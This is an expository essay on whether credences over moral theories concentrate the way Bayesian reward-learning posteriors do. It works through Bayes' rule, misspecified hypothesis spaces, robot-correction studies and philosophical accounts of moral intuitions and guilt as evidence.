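# Do credences over moral theories concentrate as reward posteriors do?

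## Two ways of being uncertain about what is valuable

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a program infers what people want from what they do. The study of moral uncertainty, a branch of ethics, concerns people who must act without knowing which moral theory is correct. Researchers in both fields often represent this uncertainty as a list of hypotheses about what is valuable, with a probability attached to each. A reward learner that updates those probabilities on a long record of human choices usually becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis, and this can happen even when every hypothesis on its list is false. It is less clear whether someone who divides belief among moral theories should expect the same, because philosophers disagree about what evidence in ethics would correspond to the recorded choices.

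### Inferring wants from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. In chess the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. Nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes these examples from earlier work. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the program observes a person's actions and searches for a reward function under which those actions would make sense. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation.

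The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations built on the estimate improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists make the same kind of inference and call it dynamic discrete choice. One group used it to predict the effects of Denmark cutting its tax on new cars, a change with little precedent in the Danish data.

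More than one reward function can explain the same choices, so behaviour alone does not show what someone wants. Both fields call this the identification problem. The online essay *Value uncertainty* gives examples. An observer who knew nothing about Garry Kasparov's abilities might conclude from his loss to the chess computer Deep Blue that he likes losing. A smoker may value cigarettes more than living longer, or may not know that smoking shortens life. Inferring preferences from behaviour therefore requires assumptions about people's beliefs, abilities and rationality.

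Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to each of many candidate reward functions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the learner as starting with a probability distribution over reward functions and updating it from an expert's demonstrations, using a model of how the expert's actions depend on the reward.

### Dividing belief among moral theories

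*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who has £20. She could spend it on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

Utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally, favours the nets. Kantian ethics judges an act by whether everybody could adopt its principle and whether it treats people as more than means to an end. On most readings, it requires Alice to help others sometimes but does not require this particular donation. Alice can divide her credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, between the two theories, with 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. MacAskill and colleagues do not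 assume that people have such exact credences. Alice can also have a credence in a single moral claim, such as that killing is equivalent to letting die, rather than in a complete theory.

Theologians were already debating moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*). Sustained modern work began with Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

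Some computer scientists have since built the philosophers' framework into machines. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents on small simulated versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can save several people by harming one. Each agent had credences in utilitarian and deontological (roughly, rule-based) theories. The paper treats a theory's choiceworthiness function, which measures how strongly the theory favours each option, as analogous to a reward function. This makes the two practices similar, except that the agents did not learn their credences from experience. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed the credences in advance, as a designer might from personal belief or a survey of the people affected, and left the question of how an agent could revise them to future research.

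A later formalism, in Szabo and Modgil's *Accounting for Context* (2025), does let credences change. Each credence represents the share of people who endorse a theory. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that is scarce because of a military blockade. The robot has too little time and computing power to forecast how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil apply a factor of 0.1 to utilitarianism in evaluating the insulin room. This adjustment reflects how reliably the robot can apply utilitarianism in a fire, not whether utilitarianism is true. In both systems the credences sum to 1, as probabilities should, but the machine's observations could never concentrate them on one theory by providing evidence for it.

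### Moral, empirical and value uncertainty

If Alice did not know how many children four nets protect, her uncertainty would be empirical, because it would concern a fact that bears on her choice. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, and it can remain even when she knows all such facts. Value uncertainty, as the essay "Value Uncertainty" uses the term, is uncertainty about what a person or group actually values.

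A reward learner faces value uncertainty, and what people value can differ from the moral theory they accept. *Value uncertainty* is written by someone who identifies, roughly and with caveats, as a classical utilitarian, but who admits to valuing things other than the well-being of conscious beings. A perfect reward learner observing this person would recover the whole mixture of values. That result would describe the person's psychology, and concluding what the person ought to do would require a further premise.

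Many moral subjectivists accept such a premise. They hold that moral truth depends on someone's judgement, perhaps that of an idealized observer, and that their own values help to determine it. For them, finding out what people value is at least part of finding out what is right, so the reward learner's problem overlaps with Alice's. Moral realists hold that moral facts do not depend on anyone's judgement. They can treat human values as evidence about morality, but then they need to explain how good that evidence is. How far the comparison between the two practices holds therefore depends partly on the nature of morality.

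Conflict between values can also be mistaken for uncertainty. The essay describes Dana, who wants to maximize welfare and also to respect people's rights absolutely. She knows that she values both. An even split between "welfare" and "rights" could represent Dana's conflict or another person's ignorance. More evidence should shift the credences of someone who is ignorant, but Dana could learn everything about herself and remain just as divided.

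### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule specifies how the probabilities of a set of hypotheses should change when evidence comes in. The probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. The two are linked by the likelihood, which is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observed evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) reasonably calls the term regrettable, since in ordinary English the likelihood of a hypothesis would mean how probable the hypothesis itself is.

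In words, the rule is to multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With two hypotheses it is easier to work with odds, the ratio of one probability to the other, because the rescaling cancels out:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For hypotheses A and B and evidence E, Bayes' rule is P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)], where P(A | E) is the probability of A given E.

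Suppose a learner observes a driver who can take either a motorway or a slower coast road to work. The learner assigns a prior of 0.8 to the hypothesis that the driver cares about speed and 0.2 to the hypothesis that the driver cares about scenery. A driver who cares about scenery would take the coast road on 90 per cent of mornings. One who cares about speed would take it on the 30 per cent of mornings when the motorway is jammed. On the first morning, the driver takes the coast road. The prior odds on scenery were 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 4. The probability of scenery has risen from 0.20 to 0.43, but speed is still more probable.

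If the driver keeps taking the coast road, and the choices on different mornings are independent given the driver's preferences, the odds triple each time.

| Coast-road trips | Odds, scenery to speed | Probability of scenery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 243 to 4 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 4 | 0.9999 |

Concentration is this movement of nearly all probability onto one hypothesis, or one group of indistinguishable hypotheses, as evidence grows. No single trip was strong evidence. The near-certainty comes from multiplying the ratios, which is legitimate only if the trips are independent. Ten mornings on the coast road during one long motorway closure would be closer to one observation than to ten.

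According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the posteriors of false hypotheses will very probably approach 0 as evidence accumulates, and the posterior of a true one may then approach 1. It may not, because some rivals give the evidence the same probability as the true hypothesis does, which is the Bayesian form of the identification problem. Suppose a third hypothesis, that the driver likes sea air, also gives the coast road a probability of 90 per cent. The likelihood ratio between scenery and sea air is then 1 every morning, so probability concentrates on the pair, but the ratio between their probabilities stays where the priors put it.

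The figures of 90 and 30 per cent depended on assumptions about traffic and about how consistently people act on their preferences, as well as on the hypotheses "cares about scenery" and "cares about speed". Hypotheses usually need auxiliary hypotheses like these to give probabilities to evidence. In a medical example from the encyclopedia's account of inductive logic, a diagnosis gives a probability to a blood-test result only when combined with claims about how the disease affects the blood. If roadworks would send even a speed-loving driver along the coast on 90 per cent of mornings, the same ten trips carry no information about which hypothesis is true. In reward learning, the auxiliary hypothesis is a model of human choice. It is much harder to say what assumption would turn "utilitarianism is true" into a probability that Alice will feel guilty over her dinner.

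### Hypotheses with no probability

The support of a prior is the set of hypotheses to which it gives more than zero probability. Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it, so a hypothesis outside the support stays at zero whatever anyone observes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes that surprising evidence can raise a credence dramatically "unless it is zero to begin with". A prior of 1 likewise stays at 1.

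Suppose the driver has no interest in views and just refuses to pay the motorway toll, and the learner's designer never thought of tolls. After ten trips the learner gives scenery a probability of 0.9999 and toll-avoidance a probability of 0, so it might suggest a scenic mountain road that also charges a toll. Statisticians call this misspecification, which means that no hypothesis in the support, taken with its model of how evidence arises, is true. The learner's arithmetic is correct, and scenery does predict the trips far better than speed does. But the probability of 0.9999 doesn't measure how scenery compares with explanations the designer left out.

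For this reason the encyclopedia entry states posteriors relative to a list of alternatives. Doctors have not identified every disease, and physicists may be unable to formulate every possible theory of space and time. When evidence drives the probabilities of all of a hypothesis's listed rivals towards zero, its probability relative to the list goes to 1, but its unrestricted probability need not, because an alternative missing from the list might fit the evidence better.

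### Three separate questions

Whether moral credences concentrate as reward posteriors do, and whether that would be harmful, depends on how the credences change, which decision rule is applied to them, and whether the hypotheses considered include the correct one. Discussions often conflate these three issues, although resolving one settles little about the others.

Work on moral uncertainty has mostly been about decision rules. MacAskill and colleagues argue briefly that people should be at least reasonably unsure of their moral views, set aside the question of which credences to have, and ask how someone should act given the credences they do have. Hänni and Popper (2023), in the draft *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, separate the two questions differently, considering a single decision first and only then letting the decision-maker update on "moral observations".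 So a theory of how to act on moral credences could be right without implying anything about whether those credences will concentrate.

A person's decision rule determines how much their uncertainty affects their conduct. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) selects the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by credence. In a moral parliament, each theory has seats in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain or vote. A cruder rule is to follow the theory one finds most probable, so that someone with a credence of 0.51 in utilitarianism behaves just like someone who is certain of it. Under MEC, by contrast, someone 99 per cent sure that an act is harmless may still refrain from it if the remaining 1 per cent belongs to a theory on which the act is monstrous. Conduct is therefore poor evidence of how concentrated a person's credences are.

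Updating and hedging can only take account of the moral theories on the list. Alice may carefully split her belief between utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, revise it by Bayes' rule and then act on a sensible compromise. But if the right view of what to do with her £20 is one that nobody has thought of, she can't assign it a likelihood when she updates, include it when she averages over theories or represent it in a moral parliament.

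## How a reward learner becomes confident, rightly or wrongly

Reward learning is easier to examine than moral credence because the designer of a reward learner has to specify everything that enters the update: the candidate rewards, their priors, and the probability of each possible human choice under each candidate. Anyone can then work out how many choices the learner must observe to become nearly certain, and what it becomes certain of when the true reward is not among the candidates.

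### From choices to a posterior

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir responded to the identification problem by proposing a probability distribution over reward functions. In their example, someone keeps returning to three places, and a high reward at any one of them would explain the habit.

The learner starts with a description of the person's surroundings, a set of candidate reward functions, and a prior over those functions. The description covers the situations that can arise, the actions open to the person in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the designer has no idea what the person wants, and a prior that favours rewards near zero when most situations probably don't matter to the person.

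For each candidate R, the learner calculates the value of every action, Q(s, a; R). This is the total reward expected under R from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

People do not always take the most valuable action. The learner therefore needs an error model, which is an assumption about how and how often evidence departs from the truth it is meant to track. The typical choice, according to *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is the Boltzmann model:

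P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b; R))

The sum runs over every action b that the person could have taken, so that the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 all actions are equally probable, whatever the person wants, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best one. In between, the person often makes mistakes that lose little reward but rarely makes ones that lose a lot.

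To combine many choices, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person follows a fixed policy, a rule for acting in each situation that does not change with time or experience. The choices are then independent given the reward, so the likelihood of the whole record is the product of each choice's likelihood. Bayes' rule combines that product with the prior to give a posterior.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner acting on its posterior minimizes its expected loss by averaging the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and planning as if the average were the true reward. This has the same form as maximizing expected choiceworthiness, with reward functions in place of moral theories. Because Ramachandran and Amir cap the size of any reward, a candidate with a tiny posterior probability has little influence on the average.

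The method was tested on simulated problems with between 10 and 1,000 situations. The learner observed two slightly incompetent agents, one that had not finished learning its task and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's earlier method, which returns a single answer. The conditions were favourable because the agents were pursuing rewards of the general kind that the learner considered.

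### How fast confidence grows

Suppose a canteen offers soup or salad every day, and a learner watches which one a customer chooses. Under the first candidate reward, soup is worth 1 to the customer and salad 0. Under the second, soup is worth 0 and salad 1. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the customer chooses soup with probability 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second.

If the customer really prefers soup, each bowl multiplies the odds on the first candidate by 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, and each salad divides them by the same number. A soup adds 1 to the natural log-odds and a salad subtracts 1, so the average gain per lunch is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Twenty lunches add about 9.2, which turns even odds into odds of about 10,000 to 1.

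Luck affects the exact figure. Fourteen soups and six salads give odds of about 3,000 to 1, while fifteen and five give about 22,000 to 1. But the false candidate comes out ahead in fewer than one in a hundred runs of twenty lunches. How quickly this happens depends heavily on how consistent the customer is:

| β | Probability of soup, if the customer prefers it | Average gain in log-odds per lunch | Typical odds after 20 lunches |
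|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 12 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.52 | 17 trillion to 1 |

The table assumes that the learner has the right value of β. If the customer's β is 1 but the designer sets it to 2, each choice of soup adds 2 to the log-odds instead of 1. After twenty lunches, the learner typically concludes, correctly, that the customer prefers soup, but it puts the odds at about 100 million to 1. That is the square of the roughly 10,000 to 1 that the evidence warrants.

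The lunches, like the coast-road trips, must also be independent given the reward. They are not independent if the customer repeats the first day's order out of habit. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same assumption when it pools demonstrations from several environments.

The choices also have to be informative. The coast-road trips did not help distinguish a love of scenery from a love of sea air. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) already characterized the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

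Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver in traffic who had one of four possible rewards, and measured how much the driving revealed about which one. Identifying the reward completely would have yielded about 1.39 units of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead drove in much the same way under all four rewards, and watching this driver yielded 0.004 units. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if speed mattered enough, and watching this driver yielded 0.70 units. The short-sighted driver revealed more about the reward because the mistakes depended on it. The learner could learn from these mistakes because it had a correct model of the short-sightedness.

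Failing to tell rewards apart may be harmless while the environment stays the same, because the observed behaviour is best under all the remaining candidates. In a new environment, the best behaviour can depend on which candidate is correct. A learner may therefore be nearly certain that the correct reward is in a particular group and still not know what to do when the canteen changes its menu.

### When the true reward is missing

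Now suppose the customer doesn't care about either dish and always buys the cheaper one. Soup is cheaper on 60 per cent of days, at random, and the learner keeps no record of prices. It has two hypotheses, both false: a strong liking for soup, which gives soup a probability of 0.9, and indifference, which gives it 0.5.

After 50 lunches the customer will have chosen soup about 30 times. The likelihood ratio of indifference to a strong liking for soup is (0.5 / 0.9)³⁰ × (0.5 / 0.1)²⁰, or about two million to one. The ratio is this high because each salad is much stronger evidence against a strong liking for soup than each soup is for it. The learner therefore becomes almost certain that the customer is indifferent.

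Statisticians have studied this behaviour in general. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the support of the prior and the real process that generates the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, state that the posterior gathers around the hypotheses in the prior's support with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real process.

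The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a hypothesis q from a real process p is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. It is the average amount that each observation would add to the log-odds of the truth against q, if the truth were on the list. The 0.46 in the soup example was a divergence of this kind. For the customer who buys by price, the divergence is 0.02 for indifference and 0.31 for a strong liking for soup. Indifference therefore gains 0.29 per lunch, and 50 lunches add 14.6 to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of about two million.

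The hypothesis with the smallest divergence on the list can still be a bad one. After 1,000 lunches the customer will have had soup about 600 times, and an indifferent customer would have it at least that often in less than one in a billion runs. An ordinary statistical test would reject indifference, but Bayes' rule contains no such test. It keeps raising the probability of indifference towards 1 because a strong liking for soup predicts the record even worse.

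The mistake matters once the learner starts ordering lunch. This customer wants only that it avoid the more expensive dish, but a learner that is certain that the customer is indifferent has no reason to do so.

Sometimes the evidence favours neither of two false hypotheses. Suppose the canteen changes its prices so that soup is cheaper on half of all days. The learner now considers a mild liking for soup, which gives soup a probability of 0.6, and a mild liking for salad, which gives it 0.4. Both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Each choice of soup adds 0.41 to the log-odds of the first hypothesis over the second, and each choice of salad subtracts 0.41, so the average change is zero.

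But the log-odds follow a random walk, so their typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of lunches. Chance could easily produce a split of 512 soups to 488 salads in 1,000 lunches, and that split gives odds of about 17,000 to 1 that the customer has a mild liking for soup. In nearly three-quarters of runs of this length, the learner ends up more than 99 per cent sure of one hypothesis or the other, and which one depends only on luck.

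An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near-tie can produce the same result for a long time. If soup were cheaper on 50.1 per cent of days, the nearer hypothesis would need about 250,000 lunches for its accumulated advantage to match the typical size of the random fluctuations. With an exact tie, the posterior may never settle. In Berk's 1966 analysis, the final set can contain several hypotheses, and in one example the posterior does not converge to any distribution over them. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does concentrate on a single point, again without assuming that the model is true.

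### A correction that teaches the wrong lesson

A robot arm carries a cup across a table, and a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to their body. The robot's reward function includes the distance to the table but not the distance to people. The push also brings the cup slightly closer to the table, so the robot infers that the person wants the cup lower. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce experiments on a real arm with seven joints.

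The reward in these experiments is a weighted sum of features, such as the height of the cup above the table. The standard learning rule compares the robot's planned path with the path that the push implies, then shifts each weight in proportion to the change in its feature. The rule uses every push as evidence about the listed features because it cannot represent a push about anything else.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to deliberately correct one feature at a time, either the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person. They then varied which of these features the robot's model included. Correcting a feature missing from the model still noticeably changed the features that were in it, so a robot using the standard rule would have learned something from those corrections.

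Their repair is to estimate β from each push instead of fixing it in advance. Suppose a push u changes the listed features by some amount, and u* is the smallest push that would have produced the same change. The estimate is

β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and ‖u‖ its size. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it almost straight down, which makes u close to u* and β̂ large. Someone who wants it further from their body will push mostly sideways. That is a wasteful way of lowering a cup, so β̂ is small. The robot uses β̂ to calculate the probability that one of its listed features explains the push, and scales the size of its update accordingly. If that probability is close to zero, the weights hardly change.

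Another 12 people, ten of them with a technical background, then used both versions of the robot without knowing how either worked. The robot carried the cup too high in two of the four tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers measured regret, here how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the desired path.

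When the feature was missing, the version that estimated β had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two versions did equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new version. They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising because neither version could learn about a feature it lacked.

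The robot in this study kept a single best estimate of the weights, so the study shows a robot learning the wrong weights but not a posterior concentrating on them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports the same user study and adds one in which the robot tracks a full posterior. After 12 people have guided its arm through complete movements, this robot assigns probabilities to combinations of feature weights and values of β. The features in its model are efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

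When the participants tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the learner to assign a high probability to the correct weights together with a high β. Two participants strayed too close to the laptop. When the learner pooled all the demonstrations, it still identified the correct weights, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with about 100 for a single good demonstration.

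The participants then tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, a goal the model could not represent. The posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β. In effect, the robot inferred that none of its hypotheses explained the demonstrations. Pooling the 12 demonstrations strengthened this conclusion, whereas a learner with a fixed β would have used the extra data to choose among the false hypotheses.

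The repair failed in one of the arrangements they tested, which used a different starting position. Some participants who were keeping the robot away from their own bodies also kept it far from the laptop. Given one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Other participants took a short path past the laptop, and adding their demonstrations reduced the robot's confidence. A missing feature can therefore go unnoticed as long as a listed feature varies with it, and more demonstrations help only if the two features vary separately in some of them.

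A low β can also mean either that the hypotheses are wrong or that the person is careless. Bobu and colleagues expect this confusion to become more common as models become more expressive, since a flexible model usually contains some explanation for any single input. The canteen customer is an extreme case, because a learner that can adjust β will fit a soup rate of 60 per cent perfectly, as a weak or careless preference for soup. A poor fit can show only when one reward has to account for choices in situations that the learner can tell apart, and this learner cannot tell cheap-soup days from expensive ones.

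### Wrong models of the person

A learner can go wrong even when the true reward is on its list, because it has to assume which options the person had. The Boltzmann formula sums over those options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper prefers flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

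The experiments used simulated people and robots in four small grid worlds containing lava and a goal. The robot's prior always included the true reward. For each kind of mistake about the available options, 24 tests compared the robot's behaviour with that of a robot that had the options right. The median loss of reward was zero for every kind of mistake, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour.

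One kind of mismatch between the person's options and those the robot considered led to much larger losses than the rest. In these cases, the best option was one that only the robot thought available, the person had options that the robot did not consider, and the two sets partly overlapped. The average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7, while the next worst kind averaged 0.23. The person's best available choice can then be the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the person chose the better of two poor routes. Every alternative in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes through lava.

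*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a robot arm with two candidate rewards, one for keeping coffee upright and one for spilling it. The user has limited control of the arm and cannot avoid spilling at least 75 per cent of the coffee. If the robot assumes that the user could have demonstrated any movement, it infers that the user wants to spill the coffee. More demonstrations make the robot more confident of this, because the same limitation affects all of them.

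Jonnavittula and Losey proved that when users always choose the best movement available to them, a robot that overestimates their options can become completely confident in the wrong reward. A robot that underestimates their options at worst learns nothing and keeps its prior. They therefore recommend assuming too few options. Their robot compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as noisier versions of the demonstration. In a study with 10 students and three tasks, it recovered the intended reward more accurately than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did.

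Freedman and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that designers assume a large set of options. In their simulations, robots that assumed too many options tended to be underconfident, and robots that assumed too few tended to be overconfident, as long as the best option was in both sets. Jonnavittula and Losey found the opposite pattern in proofs and in simulations with less reliable users. Freedman and colleagues drew their sets of options at random from routes that would be optimal under some reward, while Jonnavittula and Losey modelled particular limitations, such as slow reactions or restricted vision. Neither recommendation looks safe as a general rule, but Jonnavittula and Losey's case is more persuasive for assistive robots, whose users often cannot demonstrate what they want.

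People who are trying to teach a robot avoid showing it their worst options, so waiting for them to reveal their limits doesn't solve the problem. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a fairly reliable user who can either tilt a cup or flip it over has at most a 29 per cent chance of flipping it even once in 50 demonstrations.

Biases in people's judgement cause similar trouble. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating a systematically biased person as a Boltzmann chooser could produce a posterior worse than the prior. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby and miss a larger one farther away. A learner using the Boltzmann model infers that the distant reward cannot be worth much more. Learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than those that assumed ordinary noise, so an error model may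 not need to be exact if it gets the kind of error right.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be when the model of the person is only slightly wrong. They first prove that when actions vary continuously, as with the force on a joystick, the inferred reward can be far from the true one. For any set of recorded actions, a person could behave as closely to the model as one likes, and the squared error in the inferred reward could still exceed half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

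The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of the actions that appear in the record and almost nothing else. Hong and colleagues point out that real people are unlikely to be biased in this way. They also prove a more encouraging result under an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once an action becomes less likely as a reward grows, further growth does not make it more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model.

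Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated biases and with recordings of 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model of the players became more accurate, and there was no sign that small modelling errors produced disastrous rewards. They also give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

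Their results concern a single best estimate of the reward, not the learner's confidence in it. A learner can be nearly certain of a false reward and still have a small error in its estimate, if the false reward is close to the true one. Near-certainty in a false reward is most harmful when even the nearest listed reward recommends very different behaviour from the true one, as indifference did for the customer who wanted the cheaper lunch.

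### The same assumptions in 2026

Most of this work on misspecification dates from 2018 to 2022, and the assumptions it examined are still in use. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, uses the standard Boltzmann model and treats an expert's actions as independent given the values of the available actions.

The method also chooses which demonstration to request next, selecting the starting situation that should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward or most improve its own performance. This is efficient when the true reward is among the candidates and the error model is right. When the true reward is missing, requests chosen to distinguish between the candidates may make the learner nearly certain of a false one sooner. A request that would reveal that the true reward is missing might be one for which all the candidates make the same wrong prediction,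 and a learner that aims only to distinguish between them would have no reason to make it.

In the same paper, the learner can act cautiously by giving extra weight to the rewards under which its behaviour would turn out worst. A canteen robot that did this could guard against the possibility that its customer strongly dislikes salad, but not against the possibility that the customer wants to save money, because that is outside its support.

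## Whether moral theories give probabilities to evidence

Like a reward function, a moral theory gives probabilities to evidence only when combined with an error model. For a reward learner, the error model is usually the Boltzmann formula. A moral theory would need a model of how closely people's feelings and judgements follow what is right. Together, the theory and the model would give the probability that Alice will feel guilty if she buys dinner, or that her friends will disapprove.

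### Intuitions as measurements

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, took the way scientists fit curves to data as a pattern for ethics. A scientist who plots a set of measurements can always draw a curve through every point, but the curve will usually predict new values badly, because it reproduces the errors in the measurements along with the underlying pattern. A straight line that misses a few points often does better. In Beckstead's proposal, the points are moral intuitions, meaning people's immediate judgements about particular cases or general principles. The curves are moral theories, and biases are the measurement error. He compares the two fields using a dropped ball as the scientific example:

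| | Science: a dropped ball | Moral philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses about the phenomenon | Possible paths of the ball | Moral theories, such as versions of utilitarianism, Kantianism and contractualism |
| Hypotheses about error | Measured positions are right on average and within an inch 95 per cent of the time | Causes of past moral mistakes; cognitive and moral biases; explanations of why people judge important cases inconsistently |
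| Observations | Recorded positions at different times | Intuitions about cases and principles, and any other relevant observations |
| Background theory | The ball moves continuously and never bounces above its starting height | Views about the nature of morality, or general moral views |

Beckstead holds that intuitions are data, and that Bayes' rule should govern credences in moral theories just as it governs credences about the ball. Each hypothesis combines a moral theory with an account of error in people's intuitions. Its prior depends on background knowledge, hunches and standards such as a preference for simplicity. Its likelihood is the probability that people would have exactly the intuitions they do if the theory and the account of error were both true.

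Beckstead says that likelihoods may be hard to construct but raise no deep philosophical problem, because the hypotheses and the observations determine them. That is right once we have an account of error. In the table, the entry on error for the ball gives a probability distribution with a stated figure, but the entry for ethics lists places to look for one. Beckstead does not supply the figures, and he accepts that nobody can yet apply the method directly.

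Even without exact figures, the framework implies that people who expect more error in their intuitions should rely more on their priors. Suppose we have intuitions about ten kinds of case, and they err independently. A complicated theory agrees with eight of the intuitions and a simple theory with five. If each intuition has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the likelihood ratio favours the complicated theory by 729 to 1. If each has only a 60 per cent chance, the ratio is 3.4 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the simple theory ten times as probable should switch to the complicated theory in the first case but not in the second.

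Beckstead uses this point against philosophers who abandon a theory because of one or two counterexamples. Some reject utilitarian accounts of value mainly because they find it intuitive that no number of headaches could be worse than a death. If that intuition came from a process that is right 60 per cent of the time, and we had no other evidence, our credence in a theory that contradicts it should be at most 0.4. But if the theory fits most of the other data, that can make it probable that this intuition is one of the mistakes.

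Beckstead makes an exception for cases like one of Derek Parfit's. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, implies that a hell improves if it gains many inhabitants who suffer slightly less than the rest. He thinks this should usually lead us to reject the theory, partly because people are so confident that adding miserable lives makes things worse. A usable error model would therefore need a much lower error rate for judgments about the hell than for judgments about the headaches, and a reason for the difference other than the wish to keep one theory and reject another.

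### Guilt, testimony and the historical record

Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, considers what else a person could observe that would bear on a moral theory, such as their own guilt. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, under which buying the dinner is wrong, and 0.4 in Kantian ethics, under which it is permissible. She buys it and feels guilty. If she believes that she feels guilty after 80 per cent of her wrong acts and 40 per cent of her permissible ones, the likelihood ratio is 2, and her credence in utilitarianism rises to 0.75.

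If she instead believes that guilt only makes people obedient members of society, and that obedience has nothing to do with right and wrong, the ratio is 1 and her credence should not change. Vallinder adds that the guilt must surprise her at least a little, because if she had known she would feel guilty, the feeling would give her no new evidence. So the figures of 80 and 40 per cent come from Alice's view of what guilt is, not from either moral theory.

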